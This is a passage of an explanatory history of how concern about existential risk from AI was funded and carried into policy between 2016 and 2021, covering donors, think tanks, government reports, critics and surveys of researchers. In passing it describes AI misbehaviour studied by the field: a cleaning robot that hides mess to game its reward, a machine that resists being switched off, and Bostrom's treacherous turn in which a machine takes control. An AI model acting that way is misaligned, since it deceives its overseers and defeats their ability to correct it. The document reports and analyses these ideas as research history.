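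In 2021, a few donors who had become rich through cryptocurrency gave on a scale the field had never seen. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $4 million, and an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million, about nine times its 2016 budget. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. This was more than ten times the sum of the table's estimates for 2014 to 2019, although little of it can have reached researchers by the end of 2021. People who compile yearly funding totals usually leave it out because it would be far larger than everything else combined. These gifts made both institutes less dependent on Open Philanthropy's judgement, but more dependent on how well their donors' cryptocurrency investments did.

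### Compared with investment in AI

Funding for AI safety was much smaller than investment in AI itself. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, as *A Billion-Dollar Myth* recounts, which was 25 times the estimated funding for the whole safety field that year. This comparison understates the gap because it includes only one investor and one company.

AI was also a minor cause for effective altruist donors. 80,000 Hours estimated that AI received 10% of their giving in 2019, compared with 44% for global health. It received a larger share of the movement's labour, about 18% of the work done by the most committed members. When the movement's leaders met in 2020, they thought AI should get 28% of its combined money and labour, about twice what it was getting. Their belief in the cause had grown faster than their spending on it, partly because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding enough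 good projects. Karnofsky had noticed in 2016 that few projects were ready to be funded, and that staff time was scarcer than money.

Nobody seems to have published a total for AI safety funding in 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $46 million on it in 2023, more than the estimate for all effective altruist donors in 2019. The largest potential source is now the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a stake in it worth about $130 billion. One of its early rounds of grants totaled $40.5 million, almost exactly the AI safety estimate for 2019, but went to groups working on civic engagement and job training, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that, as of mid-2026, the foundation had not named an executive director and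 most of its directors also sat on the company's board. The company closed a $122 billion funding round in March, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*.

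## How did research centres and think tanks carry the concern into policy?

From 2016, some of the researchers Open Philanthropy funded tried to advise governments, first from Oxford and Cambridge and later from Washington too.

### The university centres

Bostrom's institute at Oxford had a counterpart at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. The centre's staff worked on engineered diseases and environmental collapse as well as AI. In 2016 Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The new centre studied the effects of AI in general, so its staff could advise on AI without mentioning extinction.

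Both Cambridge centres had access to Parliament. Rees was a member of the House of Lords. Its Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning held a session on the dangers of technology with four witnesses, including Simon Beard from the older centre and Stephen Cave, who ran the newer one.

The group that worked most directly on government, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), grew up inside Bostrom's institute. Its director was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale who also co-wrote the 2018 survey of American opinion. In 2017 Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in Boston that superhuman AI in strategically important fields was likely within several decades and could pose existential risks. A year later, he said in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that almost a dozen people were working on the problem with him. In *GovAI Annual Report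 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding.

### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) tried to list everything the new field should study. He defined AI safety as concerned with how to build a system, and AI governance with whether the people who build and use it have the incentives, time, training and support to do so for the benefit of humanity.

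Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory realises it could have superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in persuasion, hacking or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make safe. The laboratory, its government and rival governments all have to decide what to do, and he wanted researchers to have advice ready for them.

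He described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove.
- Great powers could go to war, either because one of them feared falling behind or because machines escalated a crisis faster than people could manage.
- Superhuman systems that are not fully aligned could cause extinction or some other permanent loss.
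- Competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value in order to stay in the race.

Only the third is the argument of *Superintelligence*, and Dafoe added a political element to it. He thought misalignment was much more likely to end in disaster if laboratories or countries were racing, because safety work takes time. The fourth is close to the slow loss of control that Paul Christiano described the following year.

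Dafoe classed all four as negative externalities, the economists' term for harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Governments usually deal with such harm through taxes, rules or lawsuits. That is much harder when the harm crosses borders and generations, since no government has authority over everyone involved and future generations can't sue. Dafoe believed that the right institutions could greatly reduce, and perhaps eliminate, these risks, but in 2018 nobody knew what those institutions would look like.

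He divided the research into three parts and compared them to parts of planning a city. Studying the technical landscape is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like finding out what the developers, residents and businesses want and how their aims might conflict. Studying ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan.

One technical question was how much warning governments would get. Dafoe gave several reasons why progress might come in jumps, the simplest of which is that it may depend on whichever input is scarcest:

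progress = min(X, Y, Z)

The inputs to AI progress could be computing power, data and good algorithms. If two are in place but the third is missing, progress stays at zero until the third arrives, and then rises with it. A government that watched only what AI systems could do would have less warning than one that also tracked the inputs.

In the preface, Dafoe explained that he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for people who already prioritised them, including many effective altruists. He added that this focus did not necessarily mean such outcomes were likely. It was a sensible way to organise a young field, but officials who didn't share that priority had little reason to read the document.

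### The report on malicious uses

Six months earlier, Dafoe and 25 co-authors had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report for a wider readership on the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, had joined Bostrom's institute since reviewing *Superintelligence*. Eleven of the authors worked at that institute or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, three at OpenAI and one at Open Philanthropy. The others included digital-rights campaigners, computer-security specialists and defence analysts.

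The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year of further research followed. The report described attacks that seemed plausible and considered how to prevent them, but didn't calculate how likely each one was.

Brundage and colleagues illustrated their reasoning with spear phishing. A fraudster can send the same crude email to a million people, or study one person and write a message that person will probably believe. The second approach works better but takes much more labour. If AI does the research and writing, the fraudster can send convincing messages to many people. The researchers expected AI to make existing attacks like this cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general more effective and harder to trace. They applied the same reasoning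 to physical attacks, such as swarms of small drones, and to political ones, such as faked videos and automated surveillance.

They made four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
2. AI researchers should take possible misuse into account when they choose their work, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practice from older ones, such as computer security.
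4. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

None of these suggestions would have required a new law. As a topic for further research, Brundage and colleagues also proposed assessing the risks of some AI work before publishing it. This was a bolder suggestion, because AI researchers were used to publishing freely.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues said they focused on misuse because other researchers had paid more attention to unintended harms and nobody had surveyed deliberate ones comprehensively. This focus also had a practical advantage, since a police force or ministry can act against phishing without first accepting any theory about superintelligence.

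The report by Brundage and colleagues excluded much of what worried the Oxford and Cambridge researchers. Dafoe's agenda treats races between developers as a central problem, but Brundage and colleagues left out competition that leads developers to neglect safety, along with conflicts that fast autonomous weapons push out of control. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" and said they needed further study. They also put superhuman AI outside the report's main scope. The report therefore gave officials a good reason to talk to these researchers without giving them one to worry about extinction.

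### A think tank in Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which later produced the study of news frames. The grant averaged $11 million a year, slightly more per year than the one to OpenAI. That March, Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) reported that CSET would offer non-partisan analysis to American and international policymakers.

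CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He hired a former CIA specialist on Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and co-written the malicious-use report. Officials in Washington were likely to listen to a team like this, though few would have listened to an Oxford philosopher warning about existential risk from AI.

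Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy expected that if AI kept improving quickly, people would demand government action more often, and that the details of that action could matter a great deal. Nobody could foresee those details in 2019, so it wanted officials to have well-informed advisers before they had to make decisions. It also hoped that CSET would train people for government posts.

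Open Philanthropy listed several reservations about CSET. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so useful advice might not yet be possible. Much depended on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also feared that CSET would draw attention to AI and so lead to premature regulation, the danger Holden Karnofsky had warned of in 2016. It therefore made its biggest policy investment in an organisation it trusted to be cautious about advocating policies. It remained satisfied with the result, and two more grants in 2021 brought its total to about $102 million, which CSET said was enough to keep the centre running through 2025.

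### Danzig's argument about losing control

Open Philanthropy took part of its reasoning from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. He wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Open Philanthropy paid for work to publicise it.

Danzig accepted that American forces wanted better technology than any rival, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. The main case for superiority is that it deters enemies from choosing to attack, but deterrence can't prevent accidents. Technologies that are new, complex and hard to understand will produce accidents and sabotage, along with what he called emergent effects, which come from a whole system and can't be found in any of its parts. He saw the First World War as one such effect, produced by the way countries had adapted to new technology.

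Rivals usually copy a new technology soon after it appears, and they may have lower safety standards and less money to spend on meeting them. Each American advance therefore puts more dangerous systems into the world, and those systems interact. Danzig expected the risk of losing control to grow as the United States stayed ahead. He thought keeping "humans in the loop" of automated operations helped little and would help less over time.

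He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems that would do less damage when they failed. His most demanding proposal was for the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems through shared reporting, joint contingency plans and treaties.

The argument is a strong warning against treating a lead over China as a complete safety policy, but it doesn't show that the lead is a bad idea. Danzig wrote that nobody could reliably estimate the risks, and without an estimate a general could accept every step of the argument and still think that falling behind would be worse. But Danzig reached the right audience. CNAS launched the report in June 2018 with speakers from IARPA and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre, another of the malicious-use authors, hosted.

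### What the new wording left out

Dafoe spoke to effective altruists about existential risk. Open Philanthropy's account of the CSET grant refers to accidents, arms races and the pressure to strike before losing the ability to do so, but never mentions extinction. Some of this difference was probably tactical, given how much Karnofsky disliked alarming publicity. But the security arguments were also serious in their own right. Danzig applied his argument to synthetic biology as well as AI, and it does not depend on superintelligent machines.

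Danzig and Bostrom both warned about losing control, but they meant different things by it. Danzig meant armed forces losing control of a technology, much as engineers lose control of a reactor. Bostrom meant a machine that has a reason to take control and keep it. Better testing is a good answer to the first problem, but not to the treacherous turn. Backup systems and recovery plans also help after an accident, but they would be useless after extinction and much less useful against an opponent cleverer than the people who made them.

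The emphasis on permanence also disappeared as the concern moved into policy. Bostrom and Ord treat a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers as different in kind from any other. An official who thinks in terms of accidents has little reason to treat it differently from a very large accident, and may reasonably spend the budget on smaller ones that happen more often. Some measures would help with both accidents and permanent catastrophes. For example, agreements that slow a race between great powers would give developers more time for safety.

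In his research agenda, Dafoe defined "transformative AI" broadly, to include radical changes smaller than another industrial revolution, so that his field could learn from the wider discussion of AI and contribute to it. He warned in a footnote that the broad definition might "take our eyes off the most important impacts".

### The Obama White House

The first major official text came before most of this work. In 2016 the White House held a series of public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked for written comments. According to the Future of Life Institute, many speakers at the early workshops wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of those about human-level AI.

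The government received 161 written responses, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) contains extracts from those that mentioned long-term risks. Bostrom, writing for his institute, recommended four technical problems that researchers could start on immediately, including how to stop a system from resisting interruption. Price wrote from Cambridge about I. J. Good, who once tried to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine using John Maynard Keynes as his unit of productive brainpower. Concern also came from industry, where Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing wrote that human-level AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

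Others dismissed the danger:

- Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on sentience.
- Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, had a better point, that nobody had been able to quantify the risk. He thought "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and school debating clubs.
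- Sven Koenig, for a group of AI specialists in the main American computing society, blamed the media for repeating the opinions of "celebrity non-experts".
- Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it.

Smith objected to the idea of superintelligence, but his recommendations were fairly close to Bostrom's. He called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that governments consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

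The official conclusions appeared that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council described the intelligence explosion and acknowledged that a dystopian version of it could end in human extinction, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on more distant ones.

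The council's argument was partly reasonable, since there were no powerful general systems to regulate. But if the fears were justified, a government would want to spend far more on the research and approach its rivals before a race began. The argument holds only if those steps can safely wait.

The council thought they could. Its covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance in the same period. These estimates aren't far apart, and much of the disagreement was over whether a one-in-ten chance is worth preparing for. The council also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only 24 years away.

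President Obama told *Wired* that he had asked his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers. He saw some sense in watching for benchmarks of general intelligence, and trusted that later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". Dafoe's point about scarce inputs is a reason to doubt that they would see it coming.

In the report, the council discussed the open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others, and cited a MIRI paper on the poor record of AI predictions. MIRI called the report "very promising", which suggests that its expectations had been low. But the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the recommendations on openness were too weak because officials underrated what AI would do.

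### Parliament and the commission on national security

In its 2018 report *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The day after the report came out, The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, complained about the omission. It asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear such machines, and gave Stephen Hawking as an example.

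When the Lords debated the report in November, Rees (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, praised it as "timely and balanced" and pointed out that AI was still at "the baby stage" compared with what its proponents expected. His praise doesn't prove that he agreed with the committee about superintelligence, since members of the Lords are usually polite about one another's reports.

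The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Final Report* in 2021, had the closest documented link to the people Open Philanthropy funded. Matheny was a commissioner while he ran CSET. Congress had created the commission in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman. In a letter in the *Final Report*, the executive director described its mission as "to maintain the United States' advantage" in AI. The Washington Times (2021) quoted the commission's central message, that the country "must win the AI competition" with China, and reported that the commission wanted the government to spend billions of dollars.

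This was the outlook Danzig had criticised. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (2021) also reflects his kind of concern, though less prominently. It has one chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in warfare, and another on establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems. The commission wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. These precautions against accidents and runaway escalation make sense even to someone who has never heard of the alignment problem. Matheny may have argued for them, but so might any commissioner with experience of military technology.

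### Two British texts from 2021

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a policy paper by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, in June 2021. The paper used "extreme risks" to mean both existential risks and global disasters that humanity would survive, and discussed engineered diseases, AI and how the British government manages risk in general.

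For AI, *Future Proof* recommended that the government track progress in research, bring in more technical experts, and promise not to put AI systems in control of nuclear weapons. It also proposed a chief risk officer for the whole government. The report addressed existential risk, but its proposals would also help against many lesser dangers. Ministers could therefore agree to them more easily, though it was then hard to tell whether a minister who agreed shared the concern about existential risk.

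Three months later, the British government stated in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The White House and the Lords had both mentioned superintelligence only to set it aside, whereas the British government accepted that the problem was real. The government also promised to work with security officials and leading researchers on catastrophic risks, but most of the strategy was about investment, skills and helping businesses to adopt AI. The wording clearly came from the specialist debate, but the order of publication is not enough to attribute it to *Future Proof*.

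*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a country less cautious about AI than the European Union but more willing than the United States to address its risks, and the strategy fits that description. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote for the Center for the Governance of AI, which had taken part in the debate they were assessing.

### Did any of this become law?

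No binding measure adopted before 2022 seems to have been based on concern about existential risk from AI. The White House report, the Lords report and the commission's findings were advisory, and the British strategy stated policy without creating legal duties.

The binding rules of the period had purposes other than reducing existential risk. The European Union's data-protection law, in force from 2018, restricts the use of machines alone to make important decisions about people. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Both were responses to worries about privacy and unfair treatment. The European Commission proposed a much broader AI Act in April 2021, but it was still a proposal at the end of the year and focused on uses such as recruitment, credit and policing.

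In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute had drawn up at a conference the year before. One of the 23 principles calls for planning and mitigation of the risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". The endorsement was a resolution and did not require any company or agency to change its practices.

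## Was the concern confined to one small network?

Many of the people who brought the concern into policy had already studied it, written about it or funded work on it. Critics argue that this made support look broader than it was. In their account, a few donors funded a few institutes, whose staff and friends then became the authors, journalists and policy advisers who made the case for it. A minister who read the argument in a book, on a news site and in a think-tank report would have been hearing from the same group each time.

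Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes this charge bluntly, blaming three donors for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried's money can't explain much of the concern in 2016–2021, because his Future Fund made its grants in 2022. The charge fits Moskovitz much better. *A genealogy of AI safety* uses the phrase "a one-donor field" for the years before government money overtook philanthropy, in about 2023.

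### People with several roles

| Person | Roles up to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher; technical adviser to Open Philanthropy; author of *What failure looks like* |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of the governance centre at Bostrom's institute; co-author of the malicious-use report and of surveys of the public and of AI researchers |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy; member of OpenAI's board |
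| Jason Matheny | Author of a 2007 paper on human extinction; director of CSET; member of the US commission on AI |
| Toby Ord | Researcher at Bostrom's institute; co-founder of effective altruism; adviser to the British Prime Minister's office |
| Kelsey Piper | Organiser of an effective altruism group; donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Vox journalist |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
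| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy employee; co-author of the malicious-use report; CSET researcher |

The table lists people selected for having several roles, so it can't show how typical they were. But it shows that donors, researchers, journalists and policy staff were often one another's colleagues, and sometimes the same people.

Effective altruists also mixed socially with rationalists, the community that grew up around the forum LessWrong. Piper, quoted in Freethink, remembered "a ton of overlap" between the two groups. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, warnings from those leaders do not independently confirm what LessWrong's writers believed.

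### Criticism from inside and outside

The most detailed criticism came from two members of the institutes in question. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which they thought combined three beliefs:

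- Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now.

Bostrom's original definition would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years but made no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the broader group that includes utilitarians. The field was also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and relied on very rich donors who sometimes held advisory posts.

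Cremer and Kemp's objection to these beliefs is strongest against the claim that existential risk should come before almost everything else. It is much weaker against the argument about AI, because people can object to being killed by a machine without being transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp themselves accepted that most people would want to avoid extinction.

Cremer and Kemp's best example of how a narrow group might go wrong is its choice of remedies. Ord thought AI was the largest risk of the century, yet *The Precipice* recommended research on aligned AI instead of a moratorium or a survey of what citizens wanted, and *Future Proof* gave ministers similar advice. People who look forward to advanced AI may be too quick to dismiss the option of not building it. There were other reasons to dismiss it, such as the difficulty of stopping every country at once, but Cremer and Kemp thought nobody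 had properly defended the claim that a ban was impractical. They pointed to weather modification. The United States used it as a weapon in Vietnam, but a 1976 treaty seems to have largely ended military research on it.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors examined how the network sustained itself. They called it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and studied four of its activities: building a community through forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing research, and running prize competitions. They described a hypothetical computer science student who wants to do good, joins one of the community's student societies and reads *Superintelligence* there. Discussions on the community's online forums persuade the student to work on AI risk at a technology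 company, and the same forums then supply papers on how to make the company's models safer.

Every academic field trains its own successors, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of a problem. But a university biologist usually has to persuade referees and appointment committees who don't share her theory, whereas much of the work on existential risk from AI appeared on forums where readers already took the problem seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

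Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, was harsher. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), she described the movement as "an overwhelmingly white male group" and accused it of setting off a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped effective altruism, longtermism, transhumanism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced their ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. That history may help to explain why some people find the prospect of superhuman minds so attractive, but it doesn't show whether a misaligned machine would resist being switched off.

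Women were also uneasy about advanced AI, though the network's members may have been mostly men. The Center for the Governance of AI reported that women in the 2018 survey of Americans were less supportive than men of developing high-level machine intelligence. This is only indirect evidence about existential risk, because people can oppose a technology without fearing extinction.

The critics knew one another too, which would be a poor reason to ignore what they wrote. Ahmed and Torres had papers in the same special issue of a journal, and Tech Policy Press interviewed them together for the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

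### What machine-learning researchers said

Surveys of AI researchers are a better test of whether anybody outside the network shared the concern, though Bostrom co-wrote an early one, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). It questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050.

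The two main surveys of the period went to everyone who had published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first in May and June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the second, mostly in the autumn of 2019, and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Both surveys asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

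| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 1,634 | 2,652 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) |
| What counts as high-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 20% |
| Median for "on balance good" | 25% | 27% |
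| Median for "more or less neutral" | 20% | 16% |
| Median for "on balance bad" | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 2% |

(The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer to a separate part of the question.)

The typical researcher was therefore hopeful but didn't rule out a disaster. Researchers may not have become less worried between the surveys. The second definition describes less capable machines, which might do less damage, and Zhang and colleagues considered the answers about long-run effects consistent with those from 2016.

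In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked a more direct question, showing respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about the danger of highly advanced AI. Seventy percent said it described a problem of at least moderate importance, though only 5% put that problem among the most important in the field. Sixty-three percent considered work on it less valuable than work on other problems in the field, and about 8% considered it more valuable. Many of these researchers evidently thought Russell's concern had merit but could be addressed later. Half also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely wrong than right.

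### How far the surveys can be trusted

About four-fifths of the researchers invited to each survey did not reply. If people worried about AI were more likely to reply, the medians are too high. In 2016, half the respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone else invited thought the danger negligible, about 11% of the invited researchers took it that seriously.

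Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by keeping the survey short and confidential and leaving its subject out of the invitation. They also compared people who replied with a sample of those who hadn't. The non-respondents had been in the field for an average of 11.1 years, compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had about 65% more citations. Grace and colleagues called such differences small, but the gap in citations seems too large for that description. However, neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive. Comparing careers also can't show whether the majority who didn't reply were less worried.

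The wording of the questions also made a large difference. Grace and colleagues got a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 45 years when they asked about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years when they asked about every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Many respondents probably had no settled view and worked one out on the spot, so the difference between 5% and 2% deserves little weight.

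AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% both times, although the 2023 survey drew on more conferences and had 2,778 respondents. It also included questions specifically about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, but 10% when it was about people being unable to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but mentioning control seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

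The surveys weren't independent of the network either. Three of the 2016 survey's five authors worked at Bostrom's institute, and the acknowledgements thank him for inspiring it and Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute for their support. Ord, who also worked at the institute, then used his colleagues' results in *The Precipice*. The network chose the questions, but the answers came from hundreds of researchers whom the institute didn't employ.

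The results gave little support to the network's own estimates. Replacing Ord's 20% chance of losing control with the 2% from the 2019 survey would cut his overall estimate to one in a hundred. The survey question was somewhat different, since AI could be "extremely bad" for humanity without anyone losing control of it, but that difference should make the survey figure higher.

### What it meant to sign or cite

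At its January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, the Future of Life Institute adopted only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed the 23 Asilomar principles, including one on catastrophic and existential risks. This was wider support than the network could have provided by itself. California's legislature also endorsed the principles in 2018.

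But that principle only calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a billion would expect a loss of about eight of the people now alive, so he could consistently sign and do nothing. Another principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus. A sceptic who is merely uncertain could sign that too. Signing in 2017 also did not require anyone to stop or change anything, unlike the restrictions that biologists accepted on their own experiments in 1975. The signatures are good evidence that it had become respectable to mention existential risk, but they only weakly suggest that the signatories expected a catastrophe.

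*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others, made the subject easier for ordinary machine-learning researchers to work on. Its authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five ways in which a cleaning robot might go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- It is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
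- It can't keep asking people whether each object is rubbish, so it has to learn from limited supervision.
- It experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative. The second of its five problems, reward hacking, is a household robot's version of the reward tampering that worried Karnofsky. Somebody who fears superintelligence can see all five as early forms of a much larger danger, but a company that sells cleaning robots has to solve them anyway. A researcher who cited the paper was therefore accepting a list of engineering problems and didn't need to have an opinion about extinction.

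The wider literature on safety is mostly engineering too. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that yearly output had grown since 2016. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify what it sees. The least common, "undesirable behavior", includes the research closest to Bostrom's argument, on whether a machine will accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code.

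Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review understates how much research there was on existential risk, because it did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of that research appeared. But it suggests that most AI safety research in journals and at conferences should not count as support for the network's central concern. Researchers could also favour safety work without sharing that concern. In the 2019 survey, a strong majority thought AI safety research should be a priority (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). They also wanted institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication, an idea similar to one in the malicious-use report.

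### Independence and truth

Shared funding doesn't make an argument false. Cremer and Kemp made a similar point about their own criticism, writing that how representative a view is "says nothing" about whether it is right. Donors also tend to choose people who already agree with them, and their money can't have created opinions that people had already expressed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. I. J. Good wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom published his first definition of existential risk in 2002. Russell had taken up the subject in public before Open Philanthropy paid for his centre.

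It did affect how many people could spend their careers on those opinions, and which versions of them became well known. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers on existential risk and 24 for a paper that proposed a different way of thinking about it. Bostrom's papers had been out longer, but a gap that large suggests that alternatives had trouble getting attention.

Whether experts formed their views independently matters most to people who rely on their judgement. If you think a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an expert is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true than if it is false, one endorsement raises the probability to about 18%. Five independent endorsements raise it to about 78%, but if the other four experts adopted the first one's opinion, it stays at 18%. The network's members were only partly independent. They read the same books and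 took advice from one another, but they also disagreed in public, as Ben Garfinkel did about the classic arguments and Cremer and Kemp did about the whole approach.

Readers can judge for themselves whether a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, regardless of who funded the philosopher who first raised the question. The source matters more for probabilities, because nobody can derive them from the argument. Ord's 20% estimate relied on the pessimism of alignment researchers, and Joseph Carlsmith had discussed the subject mostly with people who were already worried. Insularity is a good reason to distrust such estimates, but it is harder to know what to replace them with, because a third of the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey said they had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

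## Did these years shape the debate that followed ChatGPT?

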